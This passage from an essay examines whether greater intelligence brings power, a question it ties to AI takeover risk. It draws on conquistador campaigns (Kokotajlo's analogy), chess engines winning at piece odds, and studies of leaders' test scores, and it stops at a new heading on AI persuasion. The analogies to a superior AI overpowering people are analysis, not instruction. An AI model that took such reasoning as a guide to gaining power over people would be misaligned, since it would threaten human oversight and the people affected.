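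Kokotajlo's last reply was that if a society outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to one and loses 90 per cent of its people, it still outnumbers them by 1,000 to one, so the invaders' victory still needs explaining. Barnett's answer was that such a society may also lose its chain of command and its harvests, and with them far more than 90 per cent of its power. The first epidemic in Mexico killed a much smaller share of the population, but it killed an emperor in the middle of a war. In Peru, an emperor's death led to a civil war, which gave Pizarro allies. We therefore cannot simply subtract the effect of disease and credit the rest to Spanish skill. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths*, Restall likewise explains the outcome by a combination of factors, including epidemics and the disunity of indigenous peoples.

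Seizing the ruler helped the Spaniards much more in Peru than in Mexico, where the Aztecs eventually fought on without Moctezuma. This tactic could work only where many people obeyed one person. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples remained unconquered for centuries.

The allies made the largest difference to troop numbers, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument because he counts diplomacy among the conquistadors' advantages. He asks why the Spaniards ended up on top, rather than some local ruler who used them and then got rid of them. Part of the answer, according to Carballo, is that a victorious city in central Mexico usually took tribute from the others and left them to govern themselves. The Tlaxcalans seem to have expected something similar, and did not foresee that Spain would try to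 rule directly. Spain could also keep sending ships to Mexico, and no Mexican army could reach Spain.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the successes. He points out that his three conquerors came from the same small region and period, that dozens of others had lesser successes, and that there were few failures. He adds that he had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but expected to find a third case like Cortés and Pizarro, looked for one and found it. This search is weak evidence, because someone who looks only for successes will not learn how many expeditions failed.

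Quite a few expeditions failed. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of roughly a hundred men on the coast of Yucatán. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528. They had horses, steel and years of experience in the Americas, but found no rich city to capture and no lasting allies. Hunger, disease, attacks and shipwreck killed nearly all of them, and the four known survivors reached Mexico City eight years later.

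Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck, Alvarado crossed the Andes in snow, which killed many of the indigenous people he had forced to come with him, and then found that another Spaniard had already claimed Quito. The Portuguese also failed at Aden, which Albuquerque could not take in 1513, and on the coast of China, where Chinese fleets drove their ships away in the early 1520s.

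| Expedition | Europeans | Local support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | 450–600 at first, about 2,100 in all | Tens of thousands of warriors | Captured the capital in two years |
| Pizarro in Peru | 168 at first | Inca factions, the Cañari and others | Captured the emperor at once, but resistance lasted forty years |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Some local allies | Took several ports but not Aden |
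| Narváez in Florida | About 300 inland | None that lasted | Nearly everyone died |
| Alvarado in the northern Andes | Several hundred | Mostly people he had forced to come | Gave up his claim |

These failures show that European equipment and experience were not enough by themselves. They are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible. The expeditions that won the most had many willing allies and a central government to take over, though five expeditions are too few to establish a firm rule. An essay about AI that considers only the first two rows would make takeover by a small group look much easier than it was.

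### Experience or intelligence

These victories can be explained without assuming the victors had greater mental capacity than the people they defeated. Cortés's abilities, for example, presumably did not change much after 1521. According to Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall considers him a mediocrity before he reached Mexico and incompetent in his later expeditions to Honduras and California. Even if that judgement is too harsh, Cortés did much worse on those expeditions, without the allies and opportunities he had in Mexico.

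Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. Pizarro knew from Cortés's example that capturing an emperor could paralyse an empire, and Atahualpa did not. If he had, he would probably have stayed behind his forts, though he would have been no more intelligent. The conquests therefore support the claim that knowledge, equipment and alliances bring power over others, which is closer to Bacon's maxim than to the claim that intelligence brings power.

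However, a more intelligent agent might acquire all three faster. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system with no experience of conquest might get the same benefits from its intelligence. The war in Mexico lends this some support, because the speed of learning mattered. The Aztecs learned to deal with cannon, warships and cavalry only by losing battles, and Kokotajlo concluded that they never fully mastered using pikes against horses. If they had worked out a defence after the first battle, they might have won the war.

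The argument is most convincing for knowledge that an agent can get by reading or reasoning. Equipment also requires materials and workers, and alliances depend on other people's interests. Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs long before any Spaniard arrived. A clever newcomer can notice and exploit such a conflict, as Grunberg thinks Cortés did, but Narváez found nothing comparable in Florida. An AI system would find plenty of rival governments and companies, many of which would welcome a powerful adviser. But those governments and companies can read about what happened to Tlaxcala, whereas the Incas had no warning from Mexico.

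Historians cannot determine how much difference greater intelligence would have made, because nobody can repeat the siege of Tenochtitlan with the same weapons and allies but quicker learners on one side. Chess players can run a similar test by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces and counting how often that player still wins.

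## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

When chess players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one can start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Players call this giving odds. It was so common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that people ranked amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master. Missing pieces are easy to count, so the results show how large a loss of resources skill can make up for. Chess programs, known as engines, now play far better than any person, so a game between an engine and a person can involve a larger difference in skill than a game between two people.

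### Expected scores and ratings

Chess federations measure skill with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. The zero point is a convention, as on an IQ scale, but a lead of 200 points makes the same prediction anywhere on the scale, and players can check it by playing.

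The formula can also convert a score into a rating. Someone who scores a share p of the available points has played like a person rated 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)) points above the opponents' average. Chess players call that person's rating a performance rating. For an engine that starts without a rook, it is roughly the rating of a person who would have an even match against it at those odds.

### An amateur against Stockfish

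The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, looked for the handicap at which a weak player could beat Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines. The blogger was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Usual value | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
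| Knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| Rook | 5 | Won about 2 per cent |
| Two bishops | 6 | Won about half |
| Queen | 9 | Won about 90 per cent |

The winning method was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, titotal began a queen-odds game with 39 points against 30. If each side then lost its knights and bishops, the count would be 27 against 18, so the lead would grow from 30 to 50 per cent, and the position would contain fewer traps. An extra rook was much less useful than an extra pair of bishops because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

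titotal was answering the AI safety researcher Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome. The experiment could not show how large that imbalance would have to be outside chess, as titotal acknowledged.

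The even score against Stockfish without its two bishops should have aroused suspicion, because scoring half against an engine rated 3549 means performing at 3549. For titotal, who is rated 1100, the bishops were apparently worth about 2,450 rating points. But the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to someone near the level of international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one more makes little difference. By Kaufman's estimates, two bishops should have been worth far less than 2,450 points to titotal, unless Stockfish was playing handicap chess badly.

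### Networks trained to play a piece down

Stockfish searches for the best move against the strongest replies. This works well in an even game. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search gives little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult problem over one that trades pieces and makes the human's task easier. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, creating and keeping tension matters much more than finding the best moves.

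Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained networks for handicap play. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from between 100,000 and 500,000 games. In these games, a version of Leela usually started with fewer pieces against a network that imitated human play.

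Two matches at knight odds suggest how much the training helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the older version with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a trained network. Both matches were short and most of the games were fast. But *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match at a slower pace, in which a trained network won 14 games, lost two and drew two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The best previous result by an engine in official matches at that pace and handicap was three wins, ten losses and eight draws.

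### A rook down in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, players from a strong field at a Jerusalem chess club played Leela at a classical time limit, the slow kind used in serious tournaments. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela moved at blitz speed, which gives each side only a few minutes for the whole game. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

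Leela won eighteen games and drew eight, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Dividing its 22 points by its opponents' 9 gives 2.44. The base-10 logarithm of 2.44 is 0.388, and multiplying that by 400 gives a rating difference of about 155. Adding this to the opponents' average rating of 2166 gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. An ordinary player needs a rating of 2300 to become a FIDE Master, the title just below International Master.

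Lichess, the website that hosted the games, uses Stockfish to grade the accuracy of each player's moves. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela usually won back the rook's value gradually, by making the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something.

The figure of 2321 is probably too low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. If the players' true average rating was 2266, Leela's performance rating was 2421. Leela also lets weaker opponents repeat moves for an early draw, because it plays as if they were strong enough to score half. Against the titled players, who were less willing to accept such draws, its performance rating was 2417.

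The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at classical time limits, its engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. There is less evidence for the second estimate, since Leela played only two knight-odds games in Jerusalem, winning both. In January 2025 it had played eight such games against Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion rated 2473. Benjamin won two, Leela won one and five were drawn, according to Kaufman's report, which Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. That result gives Leela a performance rating of about 2430. Its developers improved it considerably later that year, so 2600 is plausible, but a longer match against grandmasters would be much better evidence.

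### How time changes the exchange

In blitz games, Leela can give the same handicaps to far stronger players. At rook odds it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Their average rating was 2714, and Leela's score of 44.5 out of 59 corresponds to a performance rating of about 2909. At knight odds, Leela beat Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, by 8.5 to 0.5 with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Benjamin, a much weaker player, won his match, but he had an hour plus 30 seconds a move.

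More time helps the person find the traps, while Leela needs only about a second to set them. Leela Chess Zero infers from the difference between 2909 and 2321 that the slower pace was worth almost 600 points to Leela's opponents, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 in ordinary chess. Using Leela's performance against titled players in Jerusalem instead reduces the difference to about 490, so the extra 100 points may reflect the weaker field rather than anything special about handicap chess.

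Results against the same person give a rough estimate of how much a larger handicap weakens an engine. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. By the formula, those scores put Leela about 340 and 130 points ahead of him. Giving up a rook instead of a knight therefore reduced its lead by about 210 points, close to the 200-point difference between the two estimates for classical chess. The agreement may be partly luck, since both matches were short and Leela had better hardware in the second.

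Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a more recent test. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 in a row. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela performed at about 2582 on the international federation's blitz scale, and more than 100 points higher at faster time limits. Beating Leela took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second a move added more than a minute to a three-minute game. Practice also helped the human players, because most of the slower games came after people had gained experience at the faster pace. Xiong said that many earlier games against Leela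 at queen odds had helped him.

Games between Leela and ordinary visitors to Lichess are far more numerous but less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* estimates that its ratings for Leela are a couple of hundred points too high, for two reasons. People who start to win often stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Some people also copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual.

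### Two kinds of chess ability

At ordinary chess, Stockfish is slightly better than Leela. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists six successive finals of a leading engine championship in which Leela lost to Stockfish, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. By the Elo formula, Leela was between about 14 and 60 rating points weaker.

At queen odds the order is reversed, and Leela is far stronger than Stockfish. titotal, whose Lichess rapid rating was 1600, won about 90 per cent of games against Stockfish at these odds. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts an early version of Leela, which used the contempt setting but had no special training, at about 1800 for rapid games at the same odds. Someone rated 1600 would expect to score about 24 per cent against it. By the end of 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength to score 50 per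 cent against Leela at queen odds in blitz.

An experiment in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) separates the two abilities within one engine. Leela chooses a move by examining possible continuations, and each position it examines is called a node. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops this process early. After examining the opponent's replies a set number of times, the program fixes the probability it assigns to each reply, even if it later finds that the reply is a mistake. It can then examine its own plans in depth while still allowing for mistakes by the opponent. The table gives each method's win percentage at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

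| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 37 |
| 800 | 35 | 58 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 82 |

More calculation normally makes an engine stronger. In handicap chess, though, increasing the ordinary search from 800 nodes to 20,000 made it worse, because it began to play like the engines that are best in even games, and those are weaker at handicap chess. Search-contempt kept improving with more calculation. It also gained Leela about 150 points against people online.

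"Chess ability" therefore has no single measure, even though chess is one game with exact rules. Whether Stockfish ranks above Leela depends on the weight given to ordinary and handicap games, just as the order of minds A and B depended on the weights given to their abilities. The two kinds of skill are still related. Stockfish had no special training for handicap games, yet it won every game against titotal when it was only a knight down.

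Leela's results show that titotal's experiment measured how badly Stockfish plays without a queen, and is much weaker evidence of the best any player could do. The general conclusion still holds, because Leela also loses if its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. But an estimate of how large a handicap is safe can quickly become outdated, as titotal's did for queen odds.

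### Where extra skill stops helping

Leela can recover from a lost rook only because people make mistakes. A player who always found the best reply would win every game in which they had an extra queen, however skilled the engine. Some contests are too simple for extra skill to matter. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learnt a few rules can avoid mistakes and draw against any opponent. Trading pieces brings chess closer to this, because when Leela has only a rook and a king left, a careful beginner can check nearly every move it could make.

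Long-range weather prediction is complicated, but extra skill stops helping at some point. Small errors in the measurements of today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If they double every two days, halving every initial error extends a useful forecast by only two days. The smallest disturbances grow even faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A brilliant forecaster could use the measurements better but could not recover information they do not contain.

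Unlike in most struggles for power, the rules of chess are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can recruit allies, as Cortés did in Mexico. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. *Logical game* similarly distinguishes the rules of chess from a real-world match, where a player could bribe the opponent or move the pieces while nobody is looking. *Rich domain* calls a situation rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known rules do not let them set firm limits on what could happen. It describes a range from noughts and crosses to the real world, with chess near the simple end.

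This is a good reason not to apply the rating-point value of a rook to politics or war. More options give a skilled player more ways to recover from a bad start, but the better-equipped side has more options too. For example, someone with a fortune can offer the opponent a larger bribe. Some real-world goals also have limits as firm as those in weather forecasting, even if nobody knows in advance which goals.

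Hidden information and chance can also reduce the advantage of skill. An expert poker player loses many hands to beginners because the cards are hidden and dealt at random, and wins reliably only over many hands. A war or an election may happen only once, so the more skilled side may lose.

Practice is another difference between chess and war. Part of Leela's improvement came from expecting human mistakes, which needed no extra games, but its best results came after hundreds of thousands of games from the same kind of losing position. Nobody can fight a war that often. An intelligent newcomer to war might therefore do no better than Stockfish did without its queen, unless it could practise in realistic enough simulations.

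## Test scores of executives, politicians and other leaders

Chess handicaps measure how much skill helps in a game with fixed rules. Researchers can study how much intelligence helps in business and politics by comparing the test scores of people who reached high positions with everyone else's. The belief that the most intelligent people should hold those positions is much older than the tests.

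### The right to rule and the ability to rule

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the belief that intelligent people should rule to ancient Greece. Plato made the then-radical proposal that philosophers with good memories and quick minds should be kings. His pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the society he lived in. He held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, that men generally have more reason than women, and that people who lack reason are slaves by nature and better off with a master.

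For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers based their claims on God or ancestry. According to Cave, Aristotle's argument became popular again from the seventeenth century because republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called "a natural aristocracy", and colonial powers needed to justify taking other people's land. Europeans argued that peoples with less technology had weaker minds and so could not govern themselves, and they treated the guns and ships they used to conquer a country as evidence that they deserved to conquer it.

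Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. He also coined the word "eugenics" for improving humanity by breeding. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank Black Americans below Europeans in intelligence, and southern Europeans below northern ones. His 1923 book contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

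Aristotle's conclusion is about a right to rule, which no test score could establish. Even the best surgeon needs her patient's consent, and people who would govern well need the consent of those they govern. Whether intelligence helps people win power or use it well is a factual question that can't be settled by looking at Galton's motives. Cave accepts that the history does not discredit mental testing as a whole. But that history is a good reason to take particular care when checking findings that are flattering to powerful people. Brigham, for instance, treated scores that depended partly on schooling and knowledge of American life as a measure of inborn ability.

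Cave suggests that the same history makes people afraid of AI, because anyone who thinks superior minds are natural masters will expect superior machines to be masters too. He adds that wealthy white men, whose position this idea once justified, have the most to lose from such machines. This may explain who worries about AI, but it doesn't show whether the worry is justified.

Cave has a stronger case against a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who wrote that intelligence tests do not measure leadership, charisma or wisdom. Even Galton thought that great achievements took zeal and hard work as well as ability.

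### Swedish chief executives

Researchers can use Swedish military records to compare ability with some of these other qualities. Military service was compulsory, so the army tested nearly every man at 18. The tests came before the men's careers, so success cannot have raised the scores. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the scores of 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men ran a company at some point in those years.

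The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and gave him a single score for qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues call this noncognitive ability. They also looked at height, which earlier studies had linked to pay and leadership. The table describes the median head of a large company (one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion).

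| Measure | Share of the population below the median large-company head |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| Weighted combination of all three | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

These executives' cognitive score corresponds to an IQ of about 114, which is well above average, though about one man in six scored higher. Doctors, lawyers and engineers had slightly higher cognitive scores, but the executives did better in the interview.

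The interview score was the best predictor of who would run a company, followed by cognitive ability and then height. By Adams and colleagues' figures, a man would need to be about 16 centimetres taller to make up for an IQ 15 points lower. Running a company therefore does not fit Patel's suspicion that extreme power correlates even less with abstract ability than with height.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the three traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They are clearly not sufficient, because more than 60,000 men had a combination of these traits at least as good as the median large-company head's, and those in lower management alone outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. But "necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability, because 31 per cent of the large-company heads scored within the range of the lowest three-quarters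 of men.

Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits could explain only about a tenth of this premium. Founders and heirs who ran family companies, and as owners did not have to convince anyone else to appoint them, scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of other companies.

Adams and colleagues followed executives who moved from one company to another to see whether the traits affected how they used their power. The executives tended to bring certain policies with them, for example on debt and acquisitions, but the traits explained almost none of the differences between executives' policies.

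### Swedish politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish men who stood for office. Elected politicians scored above the population average on both the cognitive test and the interview, and members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so growing up in a privileged family cannot explain the whole difference.

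Sweden is a peaceful democracy in which parties choose most of the candidates. These results are therefore poor evidence about countries where people gain power through coups or purges.

### Averages over many studies

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined results from 151 samples and found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Correcting for range restriction, the tendency of a correlation to look weaker when everyone in the sample is similar, raised it to 0.27. For example, height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

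The correlation was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than when they used written tests. This fits Hobbes's view that a reputation for wisdom makes others rely on a man. But such impressions can be unfair. Cave cites an American study which found that academic fields that prize "brilliance" have fewer women and African Americans, perhaps because people associate brilliance with white men. If seeming intelligent helps people to gain power, some may gain it because of their race or sex rather than their ability.

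A correction for range restriction can also be too large. For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 0.31. Most of the original studies had tested people who already had the job, but employers had generally not chosen them by their test scores. Their scores therefore varied nearly as much as those of applicants and needed little correction. Some critics reply that omitting the correction understates how useful ability is.

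SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists, reports in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* that the best predictor may now be the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same prepared questions. In the Swedish data, the psychologist's interview was also a better predictor than the cognitive test of who would run a company.

If the correction by Judge and colleagues was also too large, the true correlation between intelligence and leadership is closer to 0.21 than to 0.27. Both figures are averages over very different kinds of leader, most of whom had much less power than a head of government.

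### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. People want a leader who is better than they are at solving problems, but they also need to understand what the leader says. Simonton assumed that they can if the leader's intelligence is no more than about one standard deviation above theirs. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. In his theory, the best level of intelligence for a leader is the one that maximizes the number of people who look up to and understand the leader, minus the number of potential critics.

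The table applies this to a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent, but able to follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The best IQ for a leader is 118, which is 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A more intelligent group would need a more intelligent leader. Simonton also expected the best IQ to be lower in groups that mainly want emotional support and higher in groups that mainly want a job done.

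Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on middle managers, most of them at multinational companies. They had scores from a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 managers, and asked each manager's subordinates, colleagues and boss to rate the manager's behaviour. On eight of the ten scales for good leadership, ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124, because the researchers estimated the subordinates' average IQ at 106.

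The fall in ratings for good leadership beyond the peak depends on very few people. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of them reached 128, roughly the level at which Antonakis and colleagues report a clear decline. The researchers also expected ratings for bad leadership to follow the opposite curve, but those ratings did not.

Ratings describe how leaders appear to others, which may differ from what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues cite research by Simonton on American presidents, in which the more brilliant ones performed better in office but had been elected by narrower margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". If this is right, intelligence could help people use power well but make it harder for them to get it, at least where power depends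 on votes.

### The plateau among top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, where it was one standard deviation above the mean, and then levelled off. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Cognitive ability was unrelated to differences in prestige among high-status occupations, such as accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament (Linköping University, 2023).

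Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau because of social background and cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier. For example, a young manager who happens to be promoted early will have a better record than an equally able colleague when the next post opens. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only men in Sweden and measured only cognitive skills, so other abilities might still distinguish the best paid.

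It is also unclear whether the plateau is real. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the study, reports that the relationship instead gets steeper near the top. This held both for the average earnings of people with a given ability and for the average ability of people with given earnings. Adams and colleagues also found no plateau among Swedish chief executives, whose pay rose with ability in a nearly straight line. But their sample was much narrower, because it left out highly paid doctors, bankers and lawyers.

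Even if there is a plateau, ability helps people reach it, since the men there scored well above average. Ability would not, however, distinguish the highest earners from other well-paid people. Income is also a rough measure of power, since a surgeon may earn more than a health minister, who has power over every hospital in the country.

### Stalin and the arithmetic of correlation

Intelligence could help people gain power even if the most powerful people, such as Stalin, are not the most intelligent. Similarly, speed helps footballers, but the best footballers are not the fastest runners. A short calculation shows how large the gap in intelligence between the most powerful and the most intelligent people could be.

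Suppose that we rank everyone by power and place the ranks on a bell curve, as IQ tests do with scores. Suppose also that ability and power are jointly normal, so that average ability rises in a straight line with power and varies equally widely at every level. If their correlation is r, a person who is z standard deviations above average in power has an expected IQ of

100 + 15 × r × z

Someone at the one-in-a-million level of power is 4.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between power and IQ is 0.3, that person's expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 4.75, or about 121. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about 136. A person at the one-in-a-million level of intelligence has an IQ of about 171.

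In a country of 100 million people, nearly 8 million have an IQ above 121, so millions would be cleverer than the typical member of the most powerful hundred. Intelligence would still make a large difference to a person's chances. With a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and power, someone with an IQ of 130 is about 20 times as likely to reach the one-in-a-million level of power as someone with an IQ of 100. Even at an IQ of 130, the chance is only about 7 in a million.

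The Swedish executives give a rough idea of the real correlation. The figures from Adams and colleagues imply that about 145 of the 1.3 million men, or one in 9,000, ran large companies. If power follows a bell curve, the median member of such a small group is about 3.9 standard deviations above average in power. The median large-company head was about 0.95 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, which gives a correlation of about 0.25 (0.95 ÷ 3.9), within the range that Judge and colleagues found for leadership. This calculation is too simple because it treats running a large company as the top of the scale of power, but it suggests that 0.3 is more realistic than 0.5. If ability levels off at the top, as Keuschnigg and colleagues report, even 121 may be too high.

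Few dictators have taken an IQ test, but the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg in 1945. Their scores ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged 128, which illustrates how little a high IQ has to do with a right to rule. If all of them had been at the one-in-a-million level of power, an average of 128 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between IQ and power. However, they were not a random sample of the powerful, and Hitler and Himmler were already dead.

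Some of the correlation may have causes other than intelligence. Rich parents, for example, can pay for a good school and introduce their children to useful people. The comparison of Swedish politicians with their brothers makes it unlikely that family background explains the whole correlation, but brothers also differ in ways other than ability.

### Benefits that go to the group

Studies of individual careers may miss much of the benefit of intelligence, because some of it goes to other people. Suppose ten workers build machines together and share the proceeds equally, and a mistake by any one of them ruins the machine. If each worker does his part correctly 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the machines work. If one worker improves to 99 per cent, 62 per cent of the machines work and all ten workers earn 4 per cent more. If all ten improve to 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the machines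 work and everyone earns 51 per cent more than at the start. Comparing the workers' pay would show no benefit from ability, because they all earn the same amount.

Intelligence may also help people to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If they play only once, cheating always scores higher. But suppose there is a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one, and the other player cooperates until cheated and never again afterwards. A player who keeps cooperating can then expect four rounds on average at 3 points each, or 12 in total. One who always cheats can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, or 8 in total. To do well, a player has to notice that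 the later losses outweigh the immediate gain, and then keep cooperating.

The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave people a reasoning test, separated high and low scorers into groups, and had each group play many repeated games. Cooperation became much more common in the high-scoring groups, and the difference was large in games where a short-run gain led to a long-run loss. When a later experiment mixed high and low scorers, the low scorers earned considerably more than they had among themselves, and the high scorers somewhat less. This is good evidence that intelligent people can benefit those around them, although a simple laboratory game is very different from a parliament or an army.

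The economist Garett Jones extended the argument to whole countries in *Hive Mind* (2015). People with higher test scores earn only modestly more than others in the same country, but countries with higher average scores are much richer. Jones infers that people gain more from living among high scorers than from scoring high themselves. He suggests that populations with higher scores save more, cooperate more and choose better governments.

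Jones's evidence is much weaker than the experiments. Many of his national averages come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for only 81 countries in their first collection and estimated 104 others from their neighbours' scores. Some samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many African studies with higher scores. International school tests, which Jones also uses, have better samples but partly measure school quality. Nobody has established that the tests work the same way everywhere, as Warne and Burningham pointed out about their own international data. Good data also matter because rankings of nations by intelligence resemble the colonial arguments that Cave describes.

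Better data would not settle whether higher test scores make countries richer or wealth raises test scores. Richer countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which raise test scores. Governments can also create large differences in wealth between populations that started with the same ability. North and South Korea had very similar populations when they separated in 1945, but South Korea is now many times richer.

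Income per person is different from national power, which also depends on how many people a country has and how they are organised. Singapore's pupils score among the highest on international tests, and its people are rich, but it has far less power over other countries than the United States does.

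## Persuasion and forecasting contests between AI and people

Much of the work of politicians and executives is persuading people and judging what is likely to happen. AI systems now compete with people at both tasks, and the results bear on power more directly than mathematics scores do. These results also test a 2025 prediction by two computer scientists that AI would not do much better than trained people at either task.

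### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

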